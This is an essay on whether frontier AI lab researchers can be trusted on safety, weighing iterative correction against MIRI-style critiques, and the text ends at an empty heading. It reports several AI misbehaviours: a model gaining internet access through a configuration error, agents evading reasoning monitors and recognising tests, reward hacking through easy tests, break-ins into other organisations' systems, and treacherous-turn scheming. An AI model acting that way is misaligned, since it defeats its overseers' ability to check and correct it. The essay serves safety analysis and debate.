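# Can mainstream AGI researchers be trusted to know what they are doing? Deference to established researchers and the case for independent safety work

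## The question and the terms in which it is argued

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People in the field call these companies laboratories. Each laboratory trains its own models, runs most of the safety tests on them, and decides whether the results are good enough to continue. People in AI safety have long disagreed about how far outsiders should accept those decisions. The question matters to governments, customers, and anyone considering a career in safety research. A newcomer who thinks the established researchers are handling the problem well will want to join them, while one who doubts it may prefer to work on whatever they are missing.

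### A disagreement in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if its progress by January fell short. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". This was a general claim, and he did not declare the next model safe. He believes that companies can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

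Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the pace of AI development, replied the next day. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supported several of Amodei's proposals for legislation but rejected the premise behind them. Lifland does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because he was writing about superintelligence and not the model Anthropic was preparing to train, he does not directly contradict Amodei about that model, but they disagree about whether building one model after another, with some care at each step, will lead to a safe outcome.

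Most people asked to choose between Amodei and Lifland cannot check the technical arguments for themselves, and neither man's position settles whom they should believe. Amodei has worked in the field since 2014 and sees evidence that no outsider sees, but he also runs a company that had just gone public and whose shares rose roughly 7% on the news. Lifland sees far less of the evidence and has published forecasts of his own to defend.

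### Three questions inside one

Asking whether AGI researchers know what they are doing raises at least three questions: whether they can build capable systems, whether they can predict what those systems will do, and whether they will notice and fix what goes wrong. Someone can consistently answer yes to the first, no to the second and perhaps to the third.

The laboratories have a strong record of building AI systems. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, recalls results from mid-2023 that convinced him and his colleagues that they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Their confidence was well placed, since three years later such models operate computers and carry out research projects. But Pachocki tells the story under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand", and he remembers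 wondering, on the night the results came in, how to alert people to what was coming.

Nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet, as OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment*, so its researchers predict behaviour from tests and observations in narrower settings. OpenAI describes how well these results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. A model may also recognise a test as a test. When OpenAI compared tests with real use, models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in practice, so the tests kept some value for ranking models, but a ranking does not show how often a given model will misbehave once people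 are using it.

Capability can also grow faster than the means of checking it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviews OpenAI's safety documentation for its November 2026 models. The larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first OpenAI released after judging that it had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. It showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its results on most alignment tests were about the same as before. Mowshowitz expects tests to grow more misleading as models improve, so he takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. He has no measurement to prove this inference, but OpenAI's own description of its tests does not rule it out.

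People disagree most about whether the evidence shows that the laboratories will catch and fix their mistakes. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI systems, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected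 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

The company stopped, looked for faults, let outsiders look too, and made repairs, which some readers will take as a reason to trust it. Others will be wary because the outsiders found faults the company had missed and nobody independent had checked the repairs. The record fits both views because they differ over how many faults remain undiscovered, which it does not show.

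Engineers in other dangerous industries have a standard form of argument about safety, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September, OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as something to aspire to, because the new behaviour that emerges at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

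By November the company wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that its new procedures gave it greater confidence to move forward safely, but that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it therefore relies on monitoring and on sandboxing, which means confining a model to machines with no live internet access. So when a laboratory calls a training run safe, it may mean that the model cannot reach anything outside the sandbox. An outsider can accept that and still doubt that anybody knows what the model would do if it were not confined.

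### Deference, alignment and two kinds of independence

Established researchers are machine-learning researchers with recognised standing in the field, in universities or companies. Most do not specialise in safety. Deferring to them means moving one's belief towards theirs because of who they are, further than one's own reading of the arguments supports. For example, a student is deferring if they find Lifland's reasoning stronger but shift towards Amodei's view because he has overseen the training of frontier models. A student who shifts because they find Amodei's reasons persuasive is not deferring. People also defer to critics.

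The distinction matters for Amodei's essay, which names some things that safety depends on, such as how carefully developers train a model and how well they can look inside it. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to find out and stop if it cannot. If that is fair, a reader who accepts those two claims is mostly trusting Amodei, because he has offered little argument for them.

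Alignment, in its narrow sense, means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and a misaligned system is one that pursues something else. Nolan also includes adherence to human values, and OpenAI, in an August 2026 post, included responsiveness to human oversight. The narrow sense is enough for most of this dispute, since the critics doubt that developers can achieve even that. The laboratories mostly rely on iterative correction, which means deploying a system, observing how it fails, and fixing the causes before the next, more capable system arrives.

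"Independent" safety work can mean two things. People are institutionally independent if no laboratory employs them, pays them or can overrule them. Work is intellectually independent if it does not assume that mainstream methods will lead to safe systems, and this kind of work can be done anywhere, including inside a laboratory.

An arrangement from November 2026 shows how the two can differ. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company, and Mowshowitz set out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Apollo is a separate organisation and will publish its own reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not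 merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it another way. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and received one large training run to study in the first phase. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

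The assessors therefore have some institutional independence, but intellectually they are close to the people they assess. Like the laboratory's own staff, they run evaluations, try to provoke bad behaviour and inspect the models' reasoning. This is useful for catching careless or self-serving work, but less useful if the shared methods have a blind spot, for instance towards models that recognise a test, because the assessors would miss the same problems as the staff. An employee working on a theory that her colleagues thought irrelevant would be in the reverse position, since she would not share their assumptions but would depend on the laboratory for her salary.

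### How the mainstream changed

Around 2010, the people who openly worked on AGI were a small group outside academic AI. One of them, Ben Goertzel, argued in 2010 that researchers would learn to make AGI safe by building and studying early versions. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, which was also outside academic AI and held that AGI would be dangerous by default.

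AGI is now the main business of the largest laboratories. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The laboratories also employ many safety researchers. Nolan reports that when Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

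The meaning of "trust the mainstream" has changed. In 2010 it would have meant trusting academics, few of whom worked on AGI, whereas in 2026 it means trusting people who expect AGI, sell its precursors and publish warnings about it. One group's record of being right or wrong is weak evidence about the other. The safety community is now also divided between insiders and critics. Nolan reports that prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared days before the share sale that the company was not a safe AI laboratory.

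### Muehlhauser's question

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, asked whether the world's elite decision-makers, a wider group than researchers, could be trusted to handle the creation of human-level AI and what came after it without the special efforts that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary.

He was concerned because otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had believed that AI was close had not taken safety very seriously. He also pointed to how badly elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and to the risk that AI might arrive suddenly, with little time to prepare.

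He also set out an opposing argument for hope, crediting its basic structure to Carl Shulman without claiming that Shulman endorsed the details. The argument is that elites are likely to act when they can see a danger coming, as they did over asteroids, and that AI will probably give visible signals, since progress in vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth. Elites would therefore take safety measures, and these would be enough, because leaders can use simple markers such as Nobel prizes to find the better experts, and early AI systems can help to solve the safety problems of later ones.

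Muehlhauser was not very reassured. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%. He also expected the safety measures to fall short. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, cautioning that the sample represented no particular group and was not strong evidence of anything.

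Two pairs of opinions in that collection still frame the debate. Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, expected that people would deal with slightly easier, lower-stakes control problems before facing each new one, and that economic incentives would push them to keep their solutions adequate. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined the same steady progress seeming successful until some system crossed a threshold and escaped control, with elites scrambling to respond too late. Anna Salamon of MIRI pointed out that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, which gives everyone a reason to cooperate. The economist James Miller drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that an investor who expects to be dead if the gamble fails can ignore that outcome and bet everything on success. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme, though Muehlhauser noted that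 he did not say why.

Events have since tested part of the hopeful chain. Signals came between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU. Companies also took safety measures. OpenAI's September pause followed directly from an incident, whereas Amodei said that no incident had prompted his delay. The last link, that the measures will be enough, looks weakest. Lifland estimates that putting off one training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The figure comes from his group's model, which he thinks slightly understates the delay. Even a delay several times longer would be a small effect for the most visible act of restraint Anthropic had yet made as a public company.

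### Where the positions part

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that the laboratories can build powerful systems. People disagree about how far that skill extends to making them safe. If smaller dangerous failures come before larger ones, as Christiano expected, researchers can learn to prevent the larger ones by correcting the smaller ones, and those who work most closely with the failures have the best claim to be believed. But if a system can behave well until it is able to do serious harm, experience with weaker systems may give researchers false confidence, and may mislead the most experienced of them the most.

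They also disagree about how money and rivalry affect the judgement of people who themselves want to survive, and about what can be learned from past experts' forecasts and safety decisions. The critics' own knowledge is in question too. Critics who argue that nobody understands these systems must include themselves, and they still have to show that their doubts have a real basis and that their research would help.

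Others object to letting the laboratories decide whether to release a model, whoever is right about the risk. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might be totally safe to release or might not, but that no frontier developer should be the one to decide. Amodei partly agrees, saying in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A government that took over the decision would still need to judge whose evidence to accept, and much of that evidence now comes from the laboratories.

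## The case for trusting established researchers to find and fix safety problems

Ben Goertzel was trying to build AGI when he replied to the Singularity Institute in 2010. The institute and his own company had provided the first funding for his project, OpenCog, in 2008. He also held the title of director of research at the institute for a time, though he says he directed only OpenCog there. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were filling his blog's comments with warnings that building AGI without a proof of its safety was much the same as killing everyone.

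In the reply, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published, Goertzel named this view the "Scary Idea". He could not find a clear written argument for it, so he assembled one from the Singularity Institute's material. The argument starts from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Its other premises are that human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with a rough copy of them could drift into ignoring us, and that AGI, once it reaches a certain level, will probably improve itself in a sudden leap, or "hard takeoff". The conclusion is that a hard takeoff from a design nobody has proved safe will probably produce a system that does not respect our right to exist. Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was much less persuaded by the rest. He thought a hard takeoff was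 possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.

He therefore proposed to learn from early systems. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics along with their thinking, and work towards a theory that fitted the experiments. Humanity would then decide whether to go on, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought most AI researchers already took a similar approach for granted. He also doubted that the institute's alternative, a proof of safety, was possible. Any proof would rest on current physics, which might change, and nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic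 computing power would be unpredictable to some degree. That unpredictability also counts against his own plan, because it makes a system harder to judge from its simpler predecessors.

Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he worried more about malicious people using early systems. He complained that the institute had shown a disaster was possible but talked as if it were likely. Goertzel (2015) made the same complaint about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The distinction between possible and likely is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. In 2010 he said he had no strong sense of how likely a good outcome was after a hard takeoff, and that finding out would require experiments with early systems.

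### The argument and its premises

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has since defended a similar view in more detail. He argues that AI becomes more capable gradually, so systems fail in small ways before they can fail catastrophically, and that researchers notice the small failures and fix their causes, not just their symptoms. They have a strong motive to do so, because a catastrophe would kill them too. They also know more than anyone else about how the systems go wrong, because they work with them every day. If all of this is true, outsiders have good reason to expect iterative correction to work and to defer to the people doing it.

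Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley when AI Impacts interviewed him for *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He guessed that there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even if longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, did nothing more. In the scenario he imagined, the AI safety field disappeared, but its past work and conscientious AI researchers remained.

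The figure was his own impression before he took other researchers' opinions into account. It covered only AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with ours, and excluded both people misusing AI and humans slowly handing the economy over to machines. Commenting on interviewer Bergal's post about the interview, he wrote that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. He later added about five percentage points to the risk after thinking more about sudden jumps in capability.

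Shah was an optimist only compared with other safety researchers, since a 10% chance of extinction is hardly reassuring. He said in the same discussion that the risk ought to be below 1%, and that he worked on alignment because of that gap.

About five months after the interview, Shah wrote in his newsletter that most of his optimism came from two general considerations rather than from his more technical views. He expected warning signs that machine-learning researchers would not ignore, and he thought the arguments for catastrophe were not watertight. His 90% estimate was therefore largely a prediction about how mainstream researchers would behave, made before he worked at a laboratory.

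Shah later joined Google DeepMind and came to run its AGI safety and alignment work. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published an interview with him in June 2026. Wiblin, the interviewer, dates the recording to 4 December 2025. Speaking for himself and not for Google, Shah said he still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify a large effort to prevent it, but he knew of no argument showing that it was the default outcome.

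One of Shah's reasons is that developers train their models on tasks that last a week or a month at most. They may well accidentally teach a model to deceive by rewarding work that only looks good, but he would expect the model to learn to cheat for a high score within that time. Taking over the world is a much longer project, and a model would need longer-term goals to attempt it. He concedes that short-term deception might generalise into long-term scheming, and that he has no argument to rule this out. His reason would also weaken if companies trained on longer tasks, which they have a commercial motive to do, since an agent that can work unattended for months is worth more than one that can work for a week.

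He was not much impressed by the examples of scheming that researchers had published by then. He thought the model in some of them seemed to be acting out an incompetent villain from science fiction. In others, it was protecting a value its developers had wanted it to have, such as refusing to help with harmful requests.

### Whether progress is gradual enough

Shah's optimism depends most on gradual progress. In 2019 he pictured AI reaching twice human ability, then three times, then four, with time to correct mistakes along the way. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted that number even less than his other estimates.

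In the later interview, Shah cited some evidence from his team's work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field. They had combined many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and the scores formed a roughly straight line when plotted against release dates going back to 2020. However, Epoch AI's own *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This faster growth is still compatible with Shah's argument, which only requires that there be no leap from one model to the next.

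But gradual progress can still leave little time. Shah expects capability to rise smoothly with the computing power and labour that go into it. If AI systems start supplying the labour, the same rise could take far fewer months, while people would still need time to investigate a failure and agree on what to do. He answers that AI could speed up safety research as well. Ordinary alignment work is much like the work that makes models more capable, so a system that can do one should be able to do the other, provided the company is willing to spend computing power on it. He is less hopeful that governments will keep up.

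Gradual progress in capability also doesn't guarantee gradual change in behaviour. Google DeepMind sets its danger thresholds with a margin of safety, which lets it rely on recent tests of an earlier model when judging what a new one can do. Shah does not think earlier tests can be relied on in the same way for a model's tendency to misbehave. That tendency depends on the details of the last stages of training, where small changes can have large effects, so he would test each new model for it. A good record across several models is therefore weaker evidence about how the next one will behave than about what it can do.

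### Whether researchers fix causes or symptoms

Some people doubted that researchers would really fix problems, and in 2019 Shah offered fairness as a counterexample. People had noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

The example shows that the field can take a problem seriously without pressure from people worried about extinction. But to support the larger claim, the research would also need to have solved the problem before the next generation of systems arrived, and Shah did not claim that it had. Fairness problems are also comparatively easy to notice, because outsiders can compare how a system treats different groups and the system has no incentive to hide the result.

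More pessimistic researchers expect developers to patch the visible fault, release the system again and hope it works. In his newsletter, Shah described MIRI as believing the problem is so hard that trial and error will only produce solutions that appear to work. He did not know why his intuition differed from theirs, so one of the main premises rests on a judgement about other people's character and habits. He said in 2019 that case studies of how people had handled earlier technologies, or of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind.

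His own team has since produced research that does address a cause. A model that has to write tests and then write code that passes them can cheat by writing very easy tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also strengthens the earlier decision to write easy tests, so the model learns to cheat. Google DeepMind's method, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each step separately, according to how useful an overseer expects that step to be. Passing the tests never affects the reward for writing them, so the model gains nothing by making them easy, even if the overseer would have missed the trick. The drawback is that the model also loses the reward for good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Shah said the team had shown that the method worked with existing language models, and he thought companies might plausibly adopt it.

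Shah's account of daily work at the company is less encouraging. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change that improves safety may make something unrelated worse. The team can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. When a problem turns up after release, the company mostly adjusts the filters around the model rather than the model itself. Filters can prevent harm, but they leave the fault in the model, and Shah acknowledges that they will not solve everything. His team also has only an advisory role, and Google's chief executive can overrule it.

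Some evidence suggests that researchers change their minds about safety as AI improves. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their views on safety, and with perhaps one exception they all named an advance in capability, such as GPT-4. This supports Shah's expectation that people will take the risk more seriously as it gets closer. But becoming more worried is only a first step towards fixing safety problems, and these researchers changed their views because models had become more powerful, not because they had traced a failure to its cause.

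### Whether self-preservation makes developers careful

Developers have a personal interest in avoiding extinction. Shah contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can fire without being harmed unless someone fires back. If a company releases an AI system that kills everyone, its own developers die too, whatever its rivals do. He concluded that racing was a bad bet for each developer because it offered a little more influence over the future but a higher chance of dying.

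A commenter under Bergal's post objected that most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company's staff are a tiny fraction of those who would die, and an even smaller fraction of everyone who might otherwise have lived. So developers who care mainly about themselves will take some precautions, but far fewer than the rest of the world would want. Shah agreed. The economist James Miller's point about investors who ignore the outcomes in which they die gives us less reason to expect even those precautions.

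Also, only people who believe in the danger will think the bet is a bad one. Shah wrote in his newsletter that he would worry more about racing if the risk was real and some people still didn't believe in it when powerful systems arrived. In December 2025 he called this disagreement over whether AI will take over the world by far the biggest obstacle to a global pause. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary has no selfish reason to slow down, however much he wants to live. This does no harm if the sceptics are right, but if they are wrong, self-preservation won't restrain the developers who most need to slow down.

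### Whether the people closest to the systems know best

Insiders sometimes know things that change how the evidence should be interpreted. For several years, outside researchers showed that they could jailbreak models, or get past their refusals with cleverly worded requests. Some concluded that companies were bad at alignment. Shah says that Google DeepMind had not tried to prevent jailbreaks, because it did not think the models of the time were capable enough for misuse to matter much, and that it began trying once they were. An outsider who saw only the successful attacks could easily have missed this, although the explanation does not show how well the later defences work.

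Expert opinion has also largely reversed on at least one practical question. Shah recalls that two or three years before the interview, people favoured training models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with the research. By late 2025, the prevailing view was that developers should filter such writing out, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI or to get around safeguards. One can see this as iterative correction working as it should, but anyone who deferred to the experts earlier would have followed advice that the experts later abandoned.

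Nobody has worked with the systems that matter most. Many people are optimistic because today's models are helpful and easy to steer, but Shah gives this little weight. He became worried about misalignment because people might be unable to follow a superhuman system's arguments or understand its reasoning, and might have to rely on other AI systems to check it. Current models don't yet pose those problems, so success with them is weak evidence about later ones. Experts on today's models therefore have a smaller advantage when judging future models. Shah also thinks outside auditors with enough access could learn the same details as employees, with fewer of their biases.

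### A system that waits

Iterative correction depends on people seeing the failures. If a system has goals its developers would not accept, and understands that they will retrain it if they find out, it has a reason to behave well until it is powerful enough to achieve those goals. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. More testing might not help, because the system would pass the tests.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that AI will become safe the way jet engines did, through steady refinement of the design rather than a separate theory worked out in advance. This kind of comparison with ordinary engineering is popular, and it is reasonable for faults that show up in testing. It is weaker if an AI system can recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which a jet engine cannot do.

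In 2019 Shah agreed that if AI did cause extinction in the way he was considering, it would almost certainly involve deception. But he found it hard to believe that nobody would have noticed any deception earlier. He expected that some systems would try to deceive people and do it badly before any could do it well, and that someone would find a model hiding information and investigate. He admitted that he had no particular argument that people couldn't mistake the deception for an ordinary error.

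One commenter accepted that researchers would catch early deception but thought they might wrongly believe they had fixed it. Shah replied that after a few such failures they would at least know to expect more. The commenter pointed out that the systems would be getting smarter in the meantime, and that only one leader of a large team would have to make the mistake. Shah answered that laws, shareholders, colleagues and public opinion constrain such leaders, and that people are generally cautious, but he did not think this ruled the scenario out. These constraints work best when somebody suspects a problem, and in this scenario everyone might believe the problem was solved.

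In December 2025 he said more directly that AI will at some point go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and that safety methods have to keep working through that transition. He imagined a system thinking, "I'm not going to do anything shady until I have the power to succeed." He argued that researchers can make progress on the underlying problems beforehand, especially on overseeing systems and understanding what goes on inside them. This is a good reason to do the research early, but it isn't evidence that methods which work before the transition will still work afterward.

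Shah also has a second line of defence, which does not require the model to be aligned. Google DeepMind plans to treat its AI systems like potentially hostile employees. Each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and would have to justify each request for more. Other software would monitor it and pass anything suspicious to a human. To take over, a system would first have to get around these controls, perhaps by copying itself to computers outside the company or running somewhere without monitors, and Shah thinks that would be hard.

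Much of the monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning. Current models can do only a limited amount of sequential thinking internally, so they have to write out intermediate steps on difficult problems. A system planning something elaborate should therefore write down parts of its plan before it acts. Shah's median guess was that this kind of monitoring would remain useful for four or five years, and he does not expect it to last forever. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement at evading such monitors in some tests is an early reason for caution, although it falls far short of reliable evasion.

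These controls could also produce the evidence most likely to change Shah's mind. He said it would be "a big deal" for him and many others if an audit found that a model had been trying to plant a security flaw so that it could steal its own weights. He wasn't sure this would ever happen, and thought it quite plausible that models would never be misaligned. He said this before the 2026 incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems, but a break-in alone doesn't show whether a model has the kind of long-term goal he had in mind.

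We would learn a great deal from finding such a case but less from not finding one, because auditors would have nothing to report whether the model was aligned or was misaligned and patient. How much a clean audit should reassure us depends on how likely the monitors were to catch a patient, misaligned model. Researchers can only estimate that by practising on models they have deliberately set up to misbehave.

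## The case that the field does not understand what it is building

Studying models set up to misbehave helps researchers prepare for a genuinely misaligned model only if that model would misbehave in a similar way, and someone has to judge whether it would. MIRI's researchers have long argued that nobody can judge such questions well without understanding far more about how intelligent systems reason. If they are right, the people building AI could be careful, honest and skilled and still not know enough to make it safe.

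Daniel Dewey gave one of the clearest short accounts of this argument, though he did not fully accept it. In 2017 he led the work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had made a grant to MIRI the year before. He assessed MIRI's main research programme that year in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017).

That programme sought a complete theoretical account of how an AI system should reason and decide. One problem was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to statements that follow from what a system already knows but would take too long to work out, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi. Another was how a system could reason reliably about a more powerful system that it cannot simulate, such as an improved version of itself. The hope was that the solutions would combine into a full description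 of an ideal reasoner, leaving aside how much computing power it would need.

### The argument as Dewey reconstructed it

Dewey had trouble getting a crisp statement of the case from his conversations with MIRI. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions, found that these neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture MIRI's views, and fell back on a simple one:

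1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to correct many kinds of system once they are capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and make decisions will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such an account will therefore probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, so they should first come to understand deeply what they are doing.

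Dewey thought the argument's force came from the value of basic understanding in guarding against problems that nobody has thought of yet. The argument does not describe any particular failure. He compared the programme to the work of Faraday, Maxwell and Turing, who started out puzzled by something fundamental and found truths that would have been hard to predict.

He agreed with much of it, accepting that some systems would reach a point after which nobody could intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried if they had no description of an advanced system that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's programme would supply one, and gave the programme a low chance of helping. He had found no case in which a complete, axiomatic description of a system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the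 problems of a real AI system. MIRI has since changed its strategy, but its complaint that the field lacks understanding does not depend on the remedy it first proposed.

### Soares's amendments

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, replied in the comments that Dewey's version was a decent summary, but he rewrote the step about minor mistakes. He meant choices that seem small early in the design but leave the finished system extremely difficult to align. He compared these to a decision made in the early 1970s about the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special zero character, called a null, instead of storing the text's length at the front. A program copying the text has to keep going until it reaches the null, so if the null is missing or comes later than expected, the program can continue into memory meant for something else. Soares noted that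 this was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

The comparison shows how a reasonable choice can become very hard to reverse once much depends on it. It is less informative about catastrophe, because people have lived with C's flaw by patching the damage.

Soares also denied that AGI code has to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone runs it, so Goertzel's objection that such a proof is impossible does not apply to this version of the argument. Soares did not think that a serious flaw would usually lead to disaster. He thought the system would most likely either not work or be so obviously misaligned that its developers would see they must not deploy it. If a safety-conscious team asked him how its project would probably fail, he would say that it might get stuck before reaching AGI, or that it might easily tell its system was misaligned but be unable to work out how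 to align it in any reasonable time.

Shah expects researchers to notice failures and fix their causes. Soares often expected them to notice too, but he doubted that they could devise a fix late in development if they had never understood how to point a system's reasoning at the right problems. A stalled project harms nobody, so the failures Soares thought most likely would end in catastrophe only if the team went ahead anyway or somebody less careful overtook it. The argument therefore also needs a premise about how people behave under pressure.

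Dewey had understood the programme as a defence against unforeseen problems, so he was puzzled when Soares replied that MIRI mostly had foreseeable ones in mind, such as a system whose goals match its designers' intentions while it is weak but diverge from them as it grows more capable. Soares then explained that no piece of research was meant to prevent one particular failure. A better understanding of how a system reasons under uncertainty, for example, was supposed to help with many failures. That is a sensible reason to do basic research, but it makes the research hard to judge from outside, because nobody can check whether it has eliminated a particular failure.

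Supporters of the programme also made different arguments for it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four of them. The most modest is that the research produces some useful knowledge along the way. Several people at MIRI have made a more ambitious argument, that the field is too confused about minds and goals to align anything yet, like engineers trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

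The other two call for a precise theory. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how an advanced AI system x will act. Building a safe system from the ground up requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one system (∃x P(x)). Predicting whatever the laboratories build requires a theory that makes it true for all of them (∀x P(x)), including systems whose inner workings nobody can read. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who claimed the research would achieve the second, though the theorist John Wentworth was aiming for it. The difference matters in practice because the companies already have a method that works commercially, and a theory that covers only some other kind of system won't make anyone safer unless they agree to switch.

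### Growing a model

The current argument relies much less on a theory of ideal reasoning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book. One of their main reasons is that companies grow AI models rather than design them. Engineers choose the training data and write the procedure that sets a model's numbers, but nobody decides what each number is for.

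In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare modern language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers had put every number in the program there for a reason, so they could have said exactly what each one meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. No one can do this for the numbers in a modern language model.

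The people who run the laboratories agree that they do not understand what they are building. AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) quotes Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn "that we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the heads and founders of the largest AI companies all describe their models as black boxes. Someone who defers to these people about safety has at least as much reason to believe them when they say this, since the admission has no obvious commercial benefit for them.

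In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The statement's signatories included LeCun and the programmer John Carmack, who runs a company that hopes to build AGI. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carmack later said that he had not proofread the statement and that the claim was clearly incorrect, and a partner at the firm conceded under questioning that it was untrue. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of models, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. A government would have avoided being misled here by asking the relevant specialists instead of counting famous names.

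### Disagreement as a sign of immaturity

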